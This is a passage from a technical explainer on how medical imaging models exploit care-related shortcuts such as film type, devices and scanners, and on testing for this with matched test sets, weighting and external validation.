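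Their networks did well on held-out films from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on films from hospitals in Spain. Performance dropped by a similar amount when they trained networks on the Spanish films, which all came from one region, and tested them on the first dataset. Using simpler networks didn't reduce the drop.

The researchers then edited films to see what the networks were using. When they swapped the laterality markers between a positive and a negative film, the negative film's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and the positive film's fell by 5.63. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size as a baseline, and the markers had a significantly greater effect. Moving the shoulders of a negative film to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive films, raised the log odds by 6.57. These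 figures come from a few individual films, so they show that the networks could respond to markers and posture but not how much each contributed to the overall score.

DeGrave and colleagues also found that networks could tell PA from AP films at hospitals they hadn't trained on. This kind of shortcut can still work at a new hospital, so the half of the performance that remained wasn't necessarily due to the lungs. However, the researchers excluded films of patients lying on their backs, so their result on projection covers only patients who were upright in both views. The difference between a standing outpatient and an intensive care patient is probably easier to detect.

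In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) created the shortcuts themselves for a more controlled test. Their main task was to diagnose heart failure on films from 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure. They selected training patients so that an attribute such as sex matched the diagnosis perfectly, then tested on 111 patients in whom the two were unrelated. Skewing the training set by sex cut the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.66. When the diagnosis was pneumonia, it cut the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.53 on one large public collection and from 0.82 to 0.63 on another.

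Sex is a fact about the patient, and the result was different for pacemakers, the one visible device they tested. A network could recognise pacemakers with an AUROC of 0.97, but training on data skewed by pacemaker didn't lower the score for heart failure. Only 9% of the patients had a pacemaker and the uncertainty was large, so this isn't good evidence that pacemakers have no effect on diagnosis. It does show that a network's ability to detect a device doesn't establish that the device will distort its diagnoses.

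Jabbour and colleagues also found a fairly simple remedy. They trained the network to detect pneumonia in data without the skew, froze everything except its last layer, and then trained that layer on the skewed heart-failure data. When the training data were skewed towards older patients, this raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84. The remedy needs a related task whose data don't have the same skew. Such a task would be hard to find for film type, because film type is associated with most serious chest diseases.

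### Studies in which the outcome is death or deterioration

When the label is a diagnosis, a chest drain is fairly clearly a shortcut, because it is a treatment rather than the disease itself. When the outcome is death, a tube may be a good predictor, and the question is how much it predicts compared with the patient's physiology. Far fewer studies bear on that question.

The most direct evidence on film type comes from a study that used no neural network. In *The hanging chin sign as a mortality predictor in geriatric patients*, Huijgens, van Baardewijk and Keijsers (2022) followed 396 people aged 65 or over who were admitted from the emergency department to a Dutch hospital's geriatric ward. They recorded each film's view and whether the patient's jaw overlapped the ribs, which happens when someone can't hold their head up.

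Patients with an AP film had 4.33 times the odds of dying in hospital of those with a PA film (95% interval 1.68 to 11.17). Patients with a hanging chin had 2.94 times the odds of those without one. Huijgens and colleagues report that the AP film and the hanging chin were both more strongly associated with death than patient variables such as age, or than APOP, a standard risk score for older emergency patients.

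An AP film was a weak predictor of death on this ward, despite its odds ratio of 4.33, because most patients had one. The published totals imply that about 50 of the 55 patients who died in hospital had an AP film, as did about 238 of the 341 who survived. Predicting death from an AP film would therefore have a sensitivity of 91%, a specificity of 30% and an AUROC of 0.61.

The comparison with age and APOP is also less one-sided than it looks, because the odds ratio for film type compares two groups, whereas the one for APOP is per percentage point of predicted risk. At 90 days, each point multiplied the odds of death by 1.02, so a difference of 39 points, or two standard deviations in this group, would multiply them by about 2.2. The AP view multiplied them by 2.17. For death in hospital, film type had the larger association even on this scale. But Huijgens and colleagues didn't test vital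 signs or blood results separately, so film type had a larger association than some facts about the patient but wasn't compared with a full set of physiological measurements.

The most useful figures on devices come from Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *An empirical study of using radiology reports and images*. They studied 9,928 intensive care patients in Boston, of whom 2,213 died there. Radiologists' reports mentioned support devices for 43.8% of the patients who died and 34.5% of those who survived. In a model that also included the reports' other findings, devices were associated with 1.27 times the hazard of death, about the same as fluid in the lungs (1.23) and consolidation (1.33).

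Predicting from the device label alone would give an AUROC of about 0.55, calculated from those two percentages. The intensive care score SAPS-II, which combines physiological measurements with age, chronic disease and type of admission, reached a C-index of 0.747 (the C-index is the equivalent of the AUROC for time until death). The gap is large, although the two measures aren't identical and a yes-or-no label is a crude summary of a patient's tubes.

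Lin and colleagues also trained a network on the 15 SAPS-II variables, which scored 0.755. Adding features from the films raised this to 0.775. Some of that gain could come from devices, since nobody removed them from the films. Some could also be an artefact of the test, because the researchers drew patients at random with replacement before splitting them into training and test sets. About half of the test entries would therefore have had a copy of the same patient in the training data. A model with a thousand image features can benefit more from such copies than one with 15 measurements.

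Other studies predict deterioration, and care can be part of that outcome, as it is with the CONCERN warning system. Rahman, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Deep Learning Approaches Using Chest Radiographs for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*, used films from 21,817 admissions in which an early warning score had already risen on an ordinary ward. The outcome was death on the ward or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. The best network had an AUROC of 0.734. The researchers mixed AP and PA films and didn't report how well the view alone would have predicted the outcome. A doctor's earlier decision to order a bedside film might predict the transfer quite well.

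*COVID-19 Image Data Collection* (2020) warns that a breathing tube visible on a film can give away the answer when a model predicts an intensive care stay, so it excludes films from patients already in intensive care. With those films excluded, the AUROC was 0.81. This removes the most obvious leak but leaves other signs of care in films taken on the wards.

There is also evidence that the lungs themselves predict death. In *Predicting Clinical Outcomes in COVID-19 using Radiomics and Deep Learning* (2020), radiologists, who could also see any tubes, scored the severity of disease in each part of the lungs. A model based on these scores predicted death with an AUROC of 0.79. Features that a computer extracted from the films gave 0.77 to 0.78, and combining the scores and features with age and sex gave 0.83.

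None of these studies shows that film type or support devices predict death better than physiology does. The Boston figures suggest that devices predict it less well, and the Dutch study compared film type with only a limited set of patient variables. Settling the question would require training one model on film type and devices and another on vital signs and blood results from the same patients. The claim that models predicting death from films rely mostly on signs of care is therefore still a hypothesis, but the pneumothorax and COVID-19 studies make it reasonable to test.

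### Inspecting a trained model

A simple first check is to train a second network to predict the care variable from the image, such as whether the film was portable or upright, or whether a tube is present. If the second network fails, a similar network probably can't use that variable as a shortcut. Success shows that the image contains the signal, but not that the original model uses it. *Label leakage through file headers* (2026) summarises a hip-fracture study in which a network identified the scanner model with an AUROC of 1.00. The researchers needed a separate, balanced test set to show that fracture prediction depended on such variables.

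Jabbour and colleagues used a more informative version for age, sex and body mass index. They measured how well the finished model's heart-failure score ranked patients by the attribute instead of by the disease. The attribute and the disease were unrelated in the test set, so a model that used only signs of heart failure should have scored about 0.5 on the attribute. This test is harder to interpret for tubes and death because patients with tubes have sicker lungs, even among survivors, so a model that ignored the tubes would still tend to give them higher scores.

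Another approach is to hide the device and see whether the prediction changes. This needs a control, such as the random patches DeGrave and colleagues used, because any edit makes a film look unlike the ones the model trained on. Suppose a model's AUROC is 0.80 on intact films, 0.74 with the tubes painted out, and 0.75 with random patches of the same size painted out instead. Then 0.05 of the 0.06 drop is due to the painting, and only 0.01 is specific to the tubes.

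The patch can also reveal the device. If the developer blacks out every tube, a model retrained on those films can use the black stripe down the middle of the chest as a sign of a tube. It is better to fill the area with plausible tissue and to edit similar areas in films without tubes. Editing films for a finished model tests what that model uses, whereas retraining on edited films tests how well a model could do without the device.

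Cropping the film to the lungs removes laterality markers and most of the shoulders, but tubes and drains often cross the lungs, and the outline of the lungs still reflects posture. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux isolated the lungs before classifying films. Their heat maps highlighted areas that radiologists also considered important. Performance still differed between films from the training sources and films from elsewhere, which suggested that dataset bias remained.

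Heat maps are probably the most popular inspection method. The software estimates how much each part of the image affected the prediction and colours the film accordingly. In the COVID-19 study, the maps highlighted laterality markers, the bottom corners of films and the diaphragm, and DeGrave and colleagues used them to decide what to edit. Heat maps are good at exposing a clearly irrelevant cue in a corner of the film.

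Heat maps are much worse at ruling out a model's use of care signals. A heat map shows where the model was sensitive but not what it detected there. If the map highlights the middle of the chest of a patient with a breathing tube, the model may be using the tube, the heart or the lungs around them. Projection changes the whole image, so there may be no particular spot to highlight. People also tend to supply their own explanations for what a map highlights. When Jabbour and colleagues trained a network to predict patients' insurance, the maps highlighted the joints and the edges of bones, and the researchers suggested that the network was estimating age from bone density. That explanation is plausible, but the map alone can't confirm it.

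Some developers try to steer the model during training instead of inspecting it afterwards. *Developing and validating multi-modal models for mortality prediction in COVID-19 patients* (2021) describes a model of 30-day mortality whose developers pushed it to use features from key parts of the chest. This should reduce its use of corner markers, but the model can still use a tube that runs through one of those parts.

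All of these methods work best when the developer already has a specific suspicion. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that the usual practice of comparing performance between subgroups works only for recorded attributes. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the drains by reading through errors, then checked whether a computer could have found them by grouping the pneumothorax films by the network's internal features. In the group with many errors, 17% of films had a drain, compared with 84% in the group with few errors. The same technique failed to separate the important subgroups in a collection of bone X-rays.

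A newer option is software that describes how two sets of images differ. *RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that takes 20 films from each set, drafts a report on each film, and asks a language model to propose differences. A second model scores each proposal by how much better it fits one full set of films than the other. The best proposals go into the next round, in which the system also zooms in on the relevant parts of the films.

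Shen and colleagues applied this to pneumonia patients, matching those who died and those who survived on age and sex. Films of patients who died in hospital showed more tubes and lines and more widespread lung disease than those of survivors. For deaths within 30 or 90 days, the difference in devices shrank and the lung findings became more prominent. In the Dutch study, the odds ratio for an AP film also fell as the follow-up got longer, from 4.33 in hospital to 1.62 over the whole period. Both results suggest that devices and AP films mostly reflect a crisis at the time of imaging. They are therefore more useful for predicting death in hospital than death over several months.

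The system's descriptions need checking, because on 57 pairs of image sets with a known difference, its top answer was right 47% of the time, and 23% of the time on the hardest pairs. The system also describes the patients' films rather than any particular model. If it finds "more tubes among those who died", a developer can hide the tubes to test whether the model uses them, but the finding alone doesn't show that it does.

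### Studying portable films only

A simple way to remove film type as a shortcut is to study only portable films, as in the first column of the worked example with 5,000 films. Intensive care is a natural place to do this because nearly all patients there have portable films.

Gok, Cavus and colleagues (2025), in *Mortality Prediction from Patient’s First Day PAAC Radiograph*, used first-day films of 510 intensive care patients at a Turkish hospital. All were X-rayed lying on their backs with the same model of mobile machine. A mortality model using ten features from the films had an AUROC of 0.88 on 100 test patients. The shared setup rules out film type as an explanation for the result, and mostly rules out the machine and the hospital.

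It doesn't rule out devices, because several of the ten features measured contrast and the spread of brightness, which metal clips, wires and tubes can affect. A follow-up from the same hospital, *Comparative Evaluation of Feature Selection Strategies for ICU Mortality Prediction* (Gok, Çavuş and colleagues, 2026), is more helpful. One of its models used only 12 features, none of them a device or a texture: findings by a radiologist who knew nothing else about the patient, two measurements of the heart and spine, and age, sex and blood group. The best of several algorithms had an AUROC of 0.95, and another scored 0.96 with just four features.

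In a larger set of 74 features, all six selection methods picked shadowing in both lungs, fluid around one or both lungs, and the curve of the spine. The lung findings are signs of disease and evidently still predict death when everyone has a portable film. The spinal curve is more ambiguous. The researchers caution that their measurement isn't a diagnosis of scoliosis, and it may partly depend on how staff positioned the patient in bed.

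The scores are also very uncertain. With 100 test patients, an AUROC of 0.88 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.81 to 0.95 even if half of them had died. Both studies come from one hospital, and neither tested its model against vital signs or blood results.

Gourdeau, Potvin and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning of chest X-rays can predict mechanical ventilation outcome*, studied patients whose care was more alike. All 161, from five hospitals in Quebec, had COVID-19 and went on a ventilator, so the decision to ventilate couldn't distinguish them. The model used bedside films, up to and including the one at intubation, to predict who would die. On new patients it had an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.66 for a score based on risk factors such as age and existing illnesses, and 0.74 for the two together. The image model had scored 0.88 in cross-validation on the training patients, so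 it performed much worse on new ones.

A study of portable films from COVID-19 patients in Michigan, *Use of machine learning to assess the prognostic utility of radiomic features*, likewise found that images may add modestly to clinical risk factors. These results are lower than the Turkish ones and probably closer to what a hospital should expect. Low scores may partly reflect how alike the patients are, so a fall in AUROC after switching to portable films doesn't show that the original model relied on film type.

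Portable films still contain many signs of care. *Deep Convolutional Approaches for the Analysis of COVID-19 Using Chest X-Ray Images*, which used portable films to detect the disease, attributes some of its errors to breathing tubes, pacemakers and other devices. Posture also varies. In the Dutch study, 76 of the 288 patients with an AP film had a hanging chin. One patient may be sitting up with a single drip while another is flat on their back with a breathing tube and three lines. To hold these differences fixed too, researchers have to choose test patients on several care variables at once.

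## Balancing the test cases on care variables

To build a matched test set, the developer picks test cases so that patients with and without the label had similar scanners, departments, order times and so on. Care then no longer predicts the label within that set, and the developer scores the same model again on it, without retraining. *Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis* (2022) recommends the same step for confounding in general, giving the example of a scanner brand that is correlated with a disease because certain hospitals have more of both.

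If the model's score stays about the same on the balanced test cases, the model can predict outcomes without the care variables. If the score falls, the model was using either those variables or real differences in illness that correlate with them.

### Hip fractures in New York

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues ran the test on 23,602 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai hospitals in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019). Software inferred from the radiologists' reports whether each X-ray showed a fracture, and 3% did. The label is therefore a diagnosis, not a later outcome such as death.

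The researchers also had five facts about each patient (age, sex, body mass index, pain and any recent fall) and 14 hospital-process variables. These included the department, the scanner, the technician, the date, the priority of the order and the wait between order and film. They trained models to predict each variable from the film alone, and the models predicted all 14 process variables better than chance. The AUROC was 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.98 for its manufacturer and 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. The AUROC for fracture was 0.78.

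A model that used only the process variables staff knew when they took the X-ray did better than that, predicting fracture with an AUROC of 0.89. Adding the image didn't improve the score.

To find out whether the image model relied on the same information, Badgeley and colleagues built four smaller test sets. Each contained all 207 fracture films from the original test set and about as many fracture-free films. The fracture-free films in the first set were chosen at random, while those in each later set came from patients who resembled the fracture patients in more and more ways.

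| Test set | Films | Patients | AUROC (95% interval) | Fracture-free films wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All test films | 5,970 | 2,256 | 0.78 (0.74–0.81) | 26% |
| Random selection | 416 | 275 | 0.77 (0.73–0.82) | 23% |
| Matched on age and sex | 405 | 252 | 0.76 (0.71–0.81) | 34% |
| Matched on all five patient variables | 416 | 217 | 0.67 (0.62–0.72) | 45% |
| Matched on patient and process variables | 411 | 186 | 0.52 (0.46–0.58) | 63% |

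The random selection is a control. It raised the share of films with fractures from 3% to half, which doesn't in itself affect the AUROC, and the AUROC barely changed. Matching on age and sex barely changed it either, so a study that matched only on those two would have found no problem with the model. After matching on all the variables, the model did no better than chance.

The last column, derived from the specificities in the paper's preprint (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2018), helps to explain the fall. Every test used the same fracture films, and the model caught about three quarters of them each time, but the number of false alarms changed. The model flagged 23% of randomly chosen fracture-free films, but 63% of those from patients whose traits and care were similar to those of the fracture patients.

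Badgeley and colleagues conclude that the model predicted fracture indirectly, through these associated variables. That seems right for this model, but its design made the result likely. They used a network trained on everyday photographs, shrank each film to 299 × 299 pixels and reduced the network's output to ten numbers per film. The scanner model was the best predictor of eight of those ten numbers. Only 572 training films had a fracture, and a thin break may not be visible after that much shrinking. The researchers accepted these simplifications because they wanted to compare many models rather than build the best one. The study shows that a model can reach 0.78 with little or no ability to detect fractures, but not how common such models are.

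It is also unclear why adding the image to the patient and process variables raised the score from 0.87 to 0.91. If the image contained nothing beyond those variables, it shouldn't have helped. It may have made up for entries missing from the records, which the researchers had to fill in with estimates. Or the model may have detected a few fractures, and 411 films were too few to show it.

The researchers also simulated a doctor who uses the model without knowing what it relies on. They combined the image score with the patient variables as if the two were independent evidence, which gave an AUROC of 0.84. A single model trained on both reached 0.86. The simulated doctor did slightly worse because some evidence was counted twice. For example, a doctor who has already considered a patient's age will count it again when the score is high partly because of age.

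### A detector whose score held up

Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on an Australian detector. Gale, Carneiro and colleagues had trained it on a decade of films from the Royal Adelaide Hospital and reported an AUROC of 0.994 in *Detecting hip fractures with radiologist-level performance using deep neural networks* (2017). The detector scored 0.99 on a random selection of test films and 0.99 on the fully matched set, with an interval of 0.98 to 1.00.

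Badgeley and colleagues attribute the contrast to the data and the design. The Adelaide detector had about twice as many training films, and 12% of them showed a fracture. Its test films all came from the emergency department, whereas the New York films also came from wards and clinics, so the Adelaide detector had less variation in care to exploit. A radiologist had checked the labels. A separate network cropped each film to the neck of the femur, the part of the thigh bone where these fractures occur, which removed the edges where markers usually appear. The detector then processed that region at 1024 × 1024 pixels. These factors all differed at once, so nobody can say which mattered most.

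The Adelaide test was also easier to pass, because fewer variables were available for matching. Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022), in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, report that their Adelaide data didn't include scanner models or imaging settings, so they couldn't match on scanner model, the variable that was easiest to recognise in the New York films. Still, the scanner is unlikely to explain much of the detector's performance. To produce an AUROC of 0.99 by itself, scanner model would have to distinguish broken hips from unbroken ones almost perfectly, and in New York the process variables together reached only 0.89.

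A model that passes a matched test can still fail for reasons unrelated to care. The 2022 audit found that the detector was wrong on half of the cases with abnormal bones or joints, compared with 2.5% of all cases. There were only six such cases, but a test set balanced on care variables would not have drawn attention to them.

### Choosing the variables and finding the matches

A care variable belongs on the matching list if it was settled by the time of the prediction, is associated with the label and could be detected by the model. Badgeley and colleagues left out variables that nobody knew when staff took the film, such as how long the radiologist would take to read it. A variable with a weak association should stay on the list. Four of their 19 patient and process variables had no significant association with fracture across all the films, but each had one on at least one scanner.

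Matching in stages, as they did, helps the reader see where the score drops, but it doesn't fully separate the causes. When they added pain, falls and body mass index to the matching, the odds of fracture on the two most used scanners also became equal. They suggest that the hospital sends patients with different symptoms to different places. Part of the score's drop from 0.76 to 0.67 may therefore be due to scanners, even though scanners weren't among the matched variables at that stage.

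The cleanest way to match test cases is to match them exactly. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, tested whether a recording of someone's voice or cough can reveal a COVID-19 infection. Most of the infected volunteers came from the national testing service, which people typically used because they had symptoms. Most of the uninfected came from a random survey of the population. A model could therefore do well by detecting any difference between the two groups.

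The researchers grouped the test participants by recruitment route, ten-year age band, gender and answers to six yes-or-no health questions. Within each group, they kept equal numbers of infected and uninfected people. From a group with 30 infected and 12 uninfected people, for instance, they would keep all 12 uninfected people and a random 12 of the infected. This left 907 infected and 907 uninfected people from a test set of 11,121. The best model's AUROC fell from 0.80 on the full test set to 0.62 on the matched one.

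Exact matches soon become too rare as variables are added, because even 14 yes-or-no variables have 16,384 possible combinations. Badgeley and colleagues instead used all the variables to calculate a distance between each pair of patients with Gower's method, which can handle numbers and categories together. They then matched each fracture film to the nearest unused fracture-free film.

Another option is to pair patients with similar propensity scores. A propensity score is the estimated probability that a patient has the label given the matching variables. *Demographic Confounding in Voice-Based Parkinson Disease Screning* applied this to 39 people with Parkinson's disease and 45 without, and accepted a pair only if the two scores were within 0.2 standard deviations of each other. Only 28 of the 39 patients could be matched. A limit like this prevents bad matches, but the result does not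 apply to the unmatched patients. In a study of deaths, those might be the patients on ventilators, if hardly any survivors had needed one.

### Checking the balance and the size

The nearest available patient may still be quite different, so the developer has to check that the matching worked. Badgeley and colleagues tested each variable for a remaining association with fracture. However, a significance test can miss an association just because the matched set is small. The standardised mean difference, which is the gap between the two groups' averages measured in standard deviations, doesn't shrink just because the sample is smaller. By convention, it should be below 0.1.

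*Evaluating the sampling effect of propensity score matching for reducing selection bias* matched two groups in a thyroid dataset on age and sex. This removed the nuisance difference in sex while preserving the difference in thyroid-stimulating hormone, which is a sign of the disease. The sex difference fell from 0.196 standard deviations to below 0.001, and the hormone difference went from 0.70 to 0.73. Matching also cut the groups from 3,481 and 291 people to 932 and 233.

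Checking one variable at a time can miss imbalances in combinations of variables, such as priority orders at weekends. A better check is to test a care-only model on the matched set, where it should score about 0.5. *Statistical Design and Analysis for Robust Machine Learning* (Pigoli, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reports an equivalent check on the COVID-19 recordings, with a model given only the participants' questionnaire and background data.

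| Test set | Background data only | Audio only (simple model) |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Deliberately difficult split | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Matched | 0.59 | 0.60 |

A score of 0.59 means the matching left some imbalance, probably in variables that weren't on the list or in ages within the same ten-year band. The audio model's 0.60 is therefore poor evidence that the infection can be heard in the voice. The background model was trained on unmatched data, so it may also have missed imbalances that the matching itself created. Fitting a new care-only model within the matched set is a good way to look for those.

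Matching discards most of the test data, which makes the score more uncertain. For a model that scores near 0.5 on n matched pairs, the 95% interval extends about 0.8/√n on either side. That is 0.15 for 28 pairs, 0.06 for the 200 or so in the New York study and 0.03 for 907. The Parkinson's model scored 0.760 on its matched set, with an interval from 0.628 to 0.877, while age alone scored 0.504. Some of the model's performance clearly remained after matching on age and sex, but the interval is too wide to show how much.

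Even the New York interval is probably too narrow, because the method treats every film as a separate case. The 411 films came from 186 patients, and two films of the same hip are not independent evidence. Resampling whole patients instead of films would account for this. When the matching involves random choices, the developer should also repeat the matching several times and report how much the score varies.

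### When matching removes real illness

Over-adjustment means holding fixed a variable that is partly a result of what the test is meant to measure. Film type is an obvious example. In the invented hospital below, staff usually take portable films of patients with severe lung disease and upright films of the rest.

| | Portable film | Upright film |
|---|---|---|
| Severe lung disease | 900 patients, 360 deaths | 100 patients, 40 deaths |
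| Mild lung disease | 100 patients, 5 deaths | 900 patients, 45 deaths |

Patients with severe disease have a 40% risk of death and patients with mild disease a 5% risk, whichever film they get. Suppose a model ignores film type and classifies every patient's lung disease correctly as "severe" or "mild", with no finer score. It labels 400 of the 450 patients who died "severe" and 950 of the 1,550 who survived "mild", which gives it an AUROC of 0.75.

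A researcher who suspects that the model uses film type builds a matched set, pairing each patient who died with a survivor who had the same type of film. Of the patients who died, 365 had portable films, so the set needs 365 survivors with portable films. But 85% of those survivors also had severe lung disease. In the matched set, the model correctly predicts survival for only 30% of the survivors, and its AUROC falls by 0.16 to 0.59, even though it never used film type.

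A model that outputs only the film type would fall from 0.70 to 0.50 on the same sets. Even a fall to 0.50 wouldn't prove that a model relied on care. If staff had taken portable films of every severe patient and upright films of every mild one, the lung model would also have fallen to 0.50, because everyone with the same film type would have had the same severity.

This is less of a worry for hip fractures. Even when two patients are closely matched on scanner, age and recent falls, one has a fracture and the other doesn't. A model that detects fractures can therefore still tell them apart, as the Adelaide detector did. Lung disease, by contrast, varies in degree, and many survivors have extensive disease. The drop to 0.52 in New York is therefore stronger evidence of a shortcut than the same drop would be for a model that predicts death.

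Coppock and colleagues faced a similar problem because they matched on coughs, sore throats and shortness of breath, all of which COVID-19 can cause. They did this deliberately, because people can report their own cough and a recording is useful only if it adds something to a questionnaire. In a simulated general population where 20% of uninfected people had symptoms, a model based on symptoms and demographic data scored 0.757, the audio model 0.733 and a combined model 0.787.

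The same argument can justify matching on film type. The staff who chose a portable film already knew that the patient couldn't stand, and a hospital may only want to know whether the model adds to that. The developer then has to describe a fall in the score as showing that the model adds less to what the staff knew, not that it never read the lungs.

One way to estimate the over-adjustment is to rescore, on the matched cases, a second model that can't detect the care variable, such as one built on routine vital signs. Any fall in its score must come from severity that the matching removed. Suppose the vital-signs model falls from 0.80 to 0.74 and the image model falls from 0.80 to 0.58. Lost severity probably doesn't explain all of the image model's fall. The 0.06 isn't an exact correction, though, because the two models may capture different aspects of illness.

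### Care that nobody recorded

Missing care variables cause the opposite error, in which a model passes even though it relies on care. Suppose a test set has equal shares of portable films among patients who died and those who survived, but nobody recorded breathing tubes. If 60% of the patients who died and 30% of the survivors had a tube, a model that detects only tubes would score 0.65 on the "matched" set.

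Coppock and colleagues tested whether something like this explained the 0.62 that remained after matching. The background noise of a recording, for example, might differ between the two recruitment routes. In one analysis, they replaced the audio features of each infected person with those of the most similar uninfected person, which should remove any sound that only infected people make. A simpler model still scored 0.55, compared with 0.60 on the original matched set. This points to some unrecorded difference between the groups. They call these analyses inconclusive.

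Many datasets lack the care variables a developer needs to run a matched test. Badgeley and colleagues note that the largest public collections of medical images came without scanner details or hospital-process variables. A developer who trains on such a collection can match on age and sex, but matching on those alone would not have revealed the shortcut in the New York data.

Adding a variable such as the ward to the matching list makes the match less likely to leave a care signal in the test cases but more likely to remove real differences in illness. For a model that predicts death, it makes sense to report the score for both a short list and a long one. The short list would hold variables with little connection to severity, such as the scanner and the technician, so a fall in the score after matching on them is fairly good evidence of a shortcut. The long list would add film type, tubes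 and ward.

### Stratifying and weighting

The developer can also hold care fixed without matching, by keeping every test case, comparing patients only within strata, as in the worked example with 5,000 chest films, and averaging the results. This wastes less data than matching and shows whether the model fails in only one stratum. Coppock and colleagues did this and found a similarly low score in every stratum.

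*Machine learning enables detection of early-stage colorectal cancer by whole-genome sequencing* arranged its cross-validation (repeated splits into training and test data) around one confounder at a time. With ordinary splits, models given only the institution a blood sample came from detected cancer with an AUROC of 0.87, and models given only the laboratory batch scored 0.72. With splits arranged around the confounder, these scores were 0.51 and 0.50. The interval for institution ran from 0.28 to 0.74, so the check for that confounder was weak.

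Weighting also keeps all the cases, but counts some more than others. In the invented hospital, 81% of the patients who died had a portable film, compared with 41% of the survivors. Counting each survivor with a portable film 1.98 times and each survivor with an upright film 0.32 times makes the share of portable films equal in the two groups. Weighting reduces precision, which depends on the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is a patient's weight. Here the 1,550 survivors have an effective sample size of about 930, which is still twice the 450 that one-to-one matching keeps. If only a handful of survivors had portable films, each would get a very large weight and the score would depend heavily on them.

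Weighting and stratifying are no protection against over-adjustment or unrecorded care, because they hold the same variables fixed.

### Training a model to avoid a known shortcut

A developer who finds a shortcut may want to train a new model without it. The simplest method is to match the training data so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label. When Coppock and colleagues did this, the score on the matched test set rose only from 0.619 to 0.635. The original model's reliance on symptoms had therefore not kept it from learning a much stronger signal, although the matched training set was also far smaller.

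A model trained on matched data can still rely on the shortcut. *Stable predictions for health related anticausal prediction tasks affected by selection biases* (2020) points out that the inputs still contain the confounding signal, so the model's performance can change in a population where care and disease are related differently. Matching both the training and the test data gives an estimate of how well a stable model could score, but it doesn't produce a stable model.

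Other methods change the model itself. In adversarial training, which Badgeley and colleagues mention as a possible remedy, a second network is trained to identify the scanner from the first network's internal features. Training penalizes the first network whenever the second succeeds, so the first learns features that reveal little about the scanner. This is reasonable for scanners but riskier for film type, because a network can predict film type from the severity of the lung disease, and the penalty would then push the first network to discard severity too.

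Comparing these methods fairly requires more than one test set. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) scores each method on the original test data, on a balanced set in which the shortcut and the label are unrelated, and on an inverted set in which 95% of the cases are combinations that were rare in training. A model that does not use the shortcut should do about equally well on all three. The inverted set is the most revealing because a model that still uses the shortcut will get most of its cases wrong.

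The developer can also erase the shortcut from the images. *Removing confounding information from fetal ultrasound images* (2023) studied scans with embedded markings that helped a network identify which standard view each scan showed. A network trained on marked scans was right 97.0% of the time on other marked scans and 85.6% of the time on unmarked ones. Four ways of covering or filling in the markings before training raised accuracy on unmarked scans to between 91.7% and 93.8%. On unmarked scans from an external source, though, accuracy was 80.5% without these changes and between 79.2% and 80.8% with them, so removing the known shortcut made no detectable difference there.

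## Testing the model in another hospital

A matched test set balances only the recorded care variables. Moving the model to another hospital also changes unrecorded ones, such as how staff position patients, which machines they use and what prompts them to order a test at night. In external validation, the developer tests the finished model, without retraining it, on patients from a hospital that supplied no training data.

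If the model relied on habits specific to the first hospital, it should do worse at the second. But it may also do worse because the patients are different, or do just as well because the two hospitals share the same habits.

### Pneumonia films from three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. They used 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai in New York and 3,807 from a hospital network in Indiana. The labels came from radiologists' reports, so the study concerns diagnosis rather than death.

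At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of films were labelled positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai films were portable films of inpatients, while all the Indiana films were of outpatients. The Mount Sinai labels also included cases where the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

A separate network learned to identify which hospital system a film came from. It was right for 99.95% of NIH films, 99.98% of Mount Sinai films and 95.6% of Indiana films. The metal "L" and "R" markers were strong clues, but the network could also identify the source from most other parts of the film.

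Site markers also exist within a single hospital. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient portable films from its emergency department ones with no errors in 6,254 test films. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's films were stored with inverted colours, which the researchers noticed only when they reviewed the images afterwards. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model built for this one hospital could have predicted it partly from which machine took the film.

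The pneumonia networks had these AUROCs:

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on Indiana | Tested on NIH and Mount Sinai together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.773 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 | 0.862 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.931 |

Each network trained at a single hospital did significantly worse at the other large hospital. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana, but Indiana had only 39 films with pneumonia, and the 95% intervals there extend about 0.08 either way.

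The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on their pooled films, but 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately. The worked example with portable films shows the same effect. In roughly three quarters of the pairs used to compute the pooled score, the film with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the film without it came from the NIH. Ranking films by hospital alone scored 0.861. A network that ranked every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film, and ordered the films within each hospital as well as this one did, would score about 0.93.

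The network probably performed about as well on the Indiana films as on those from either training hospital. Zech and colleagues report the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana as a loss of performance at an external site, but 0.815 is slightly higher than the network's score within either training hospital. The score probably dropped because the Indiana test lacked the easy comparisons between hospitals.

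To test this mechanism directly, the researchers built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but they varied the rate at each hospital. The table's third column is calculated from these rates.

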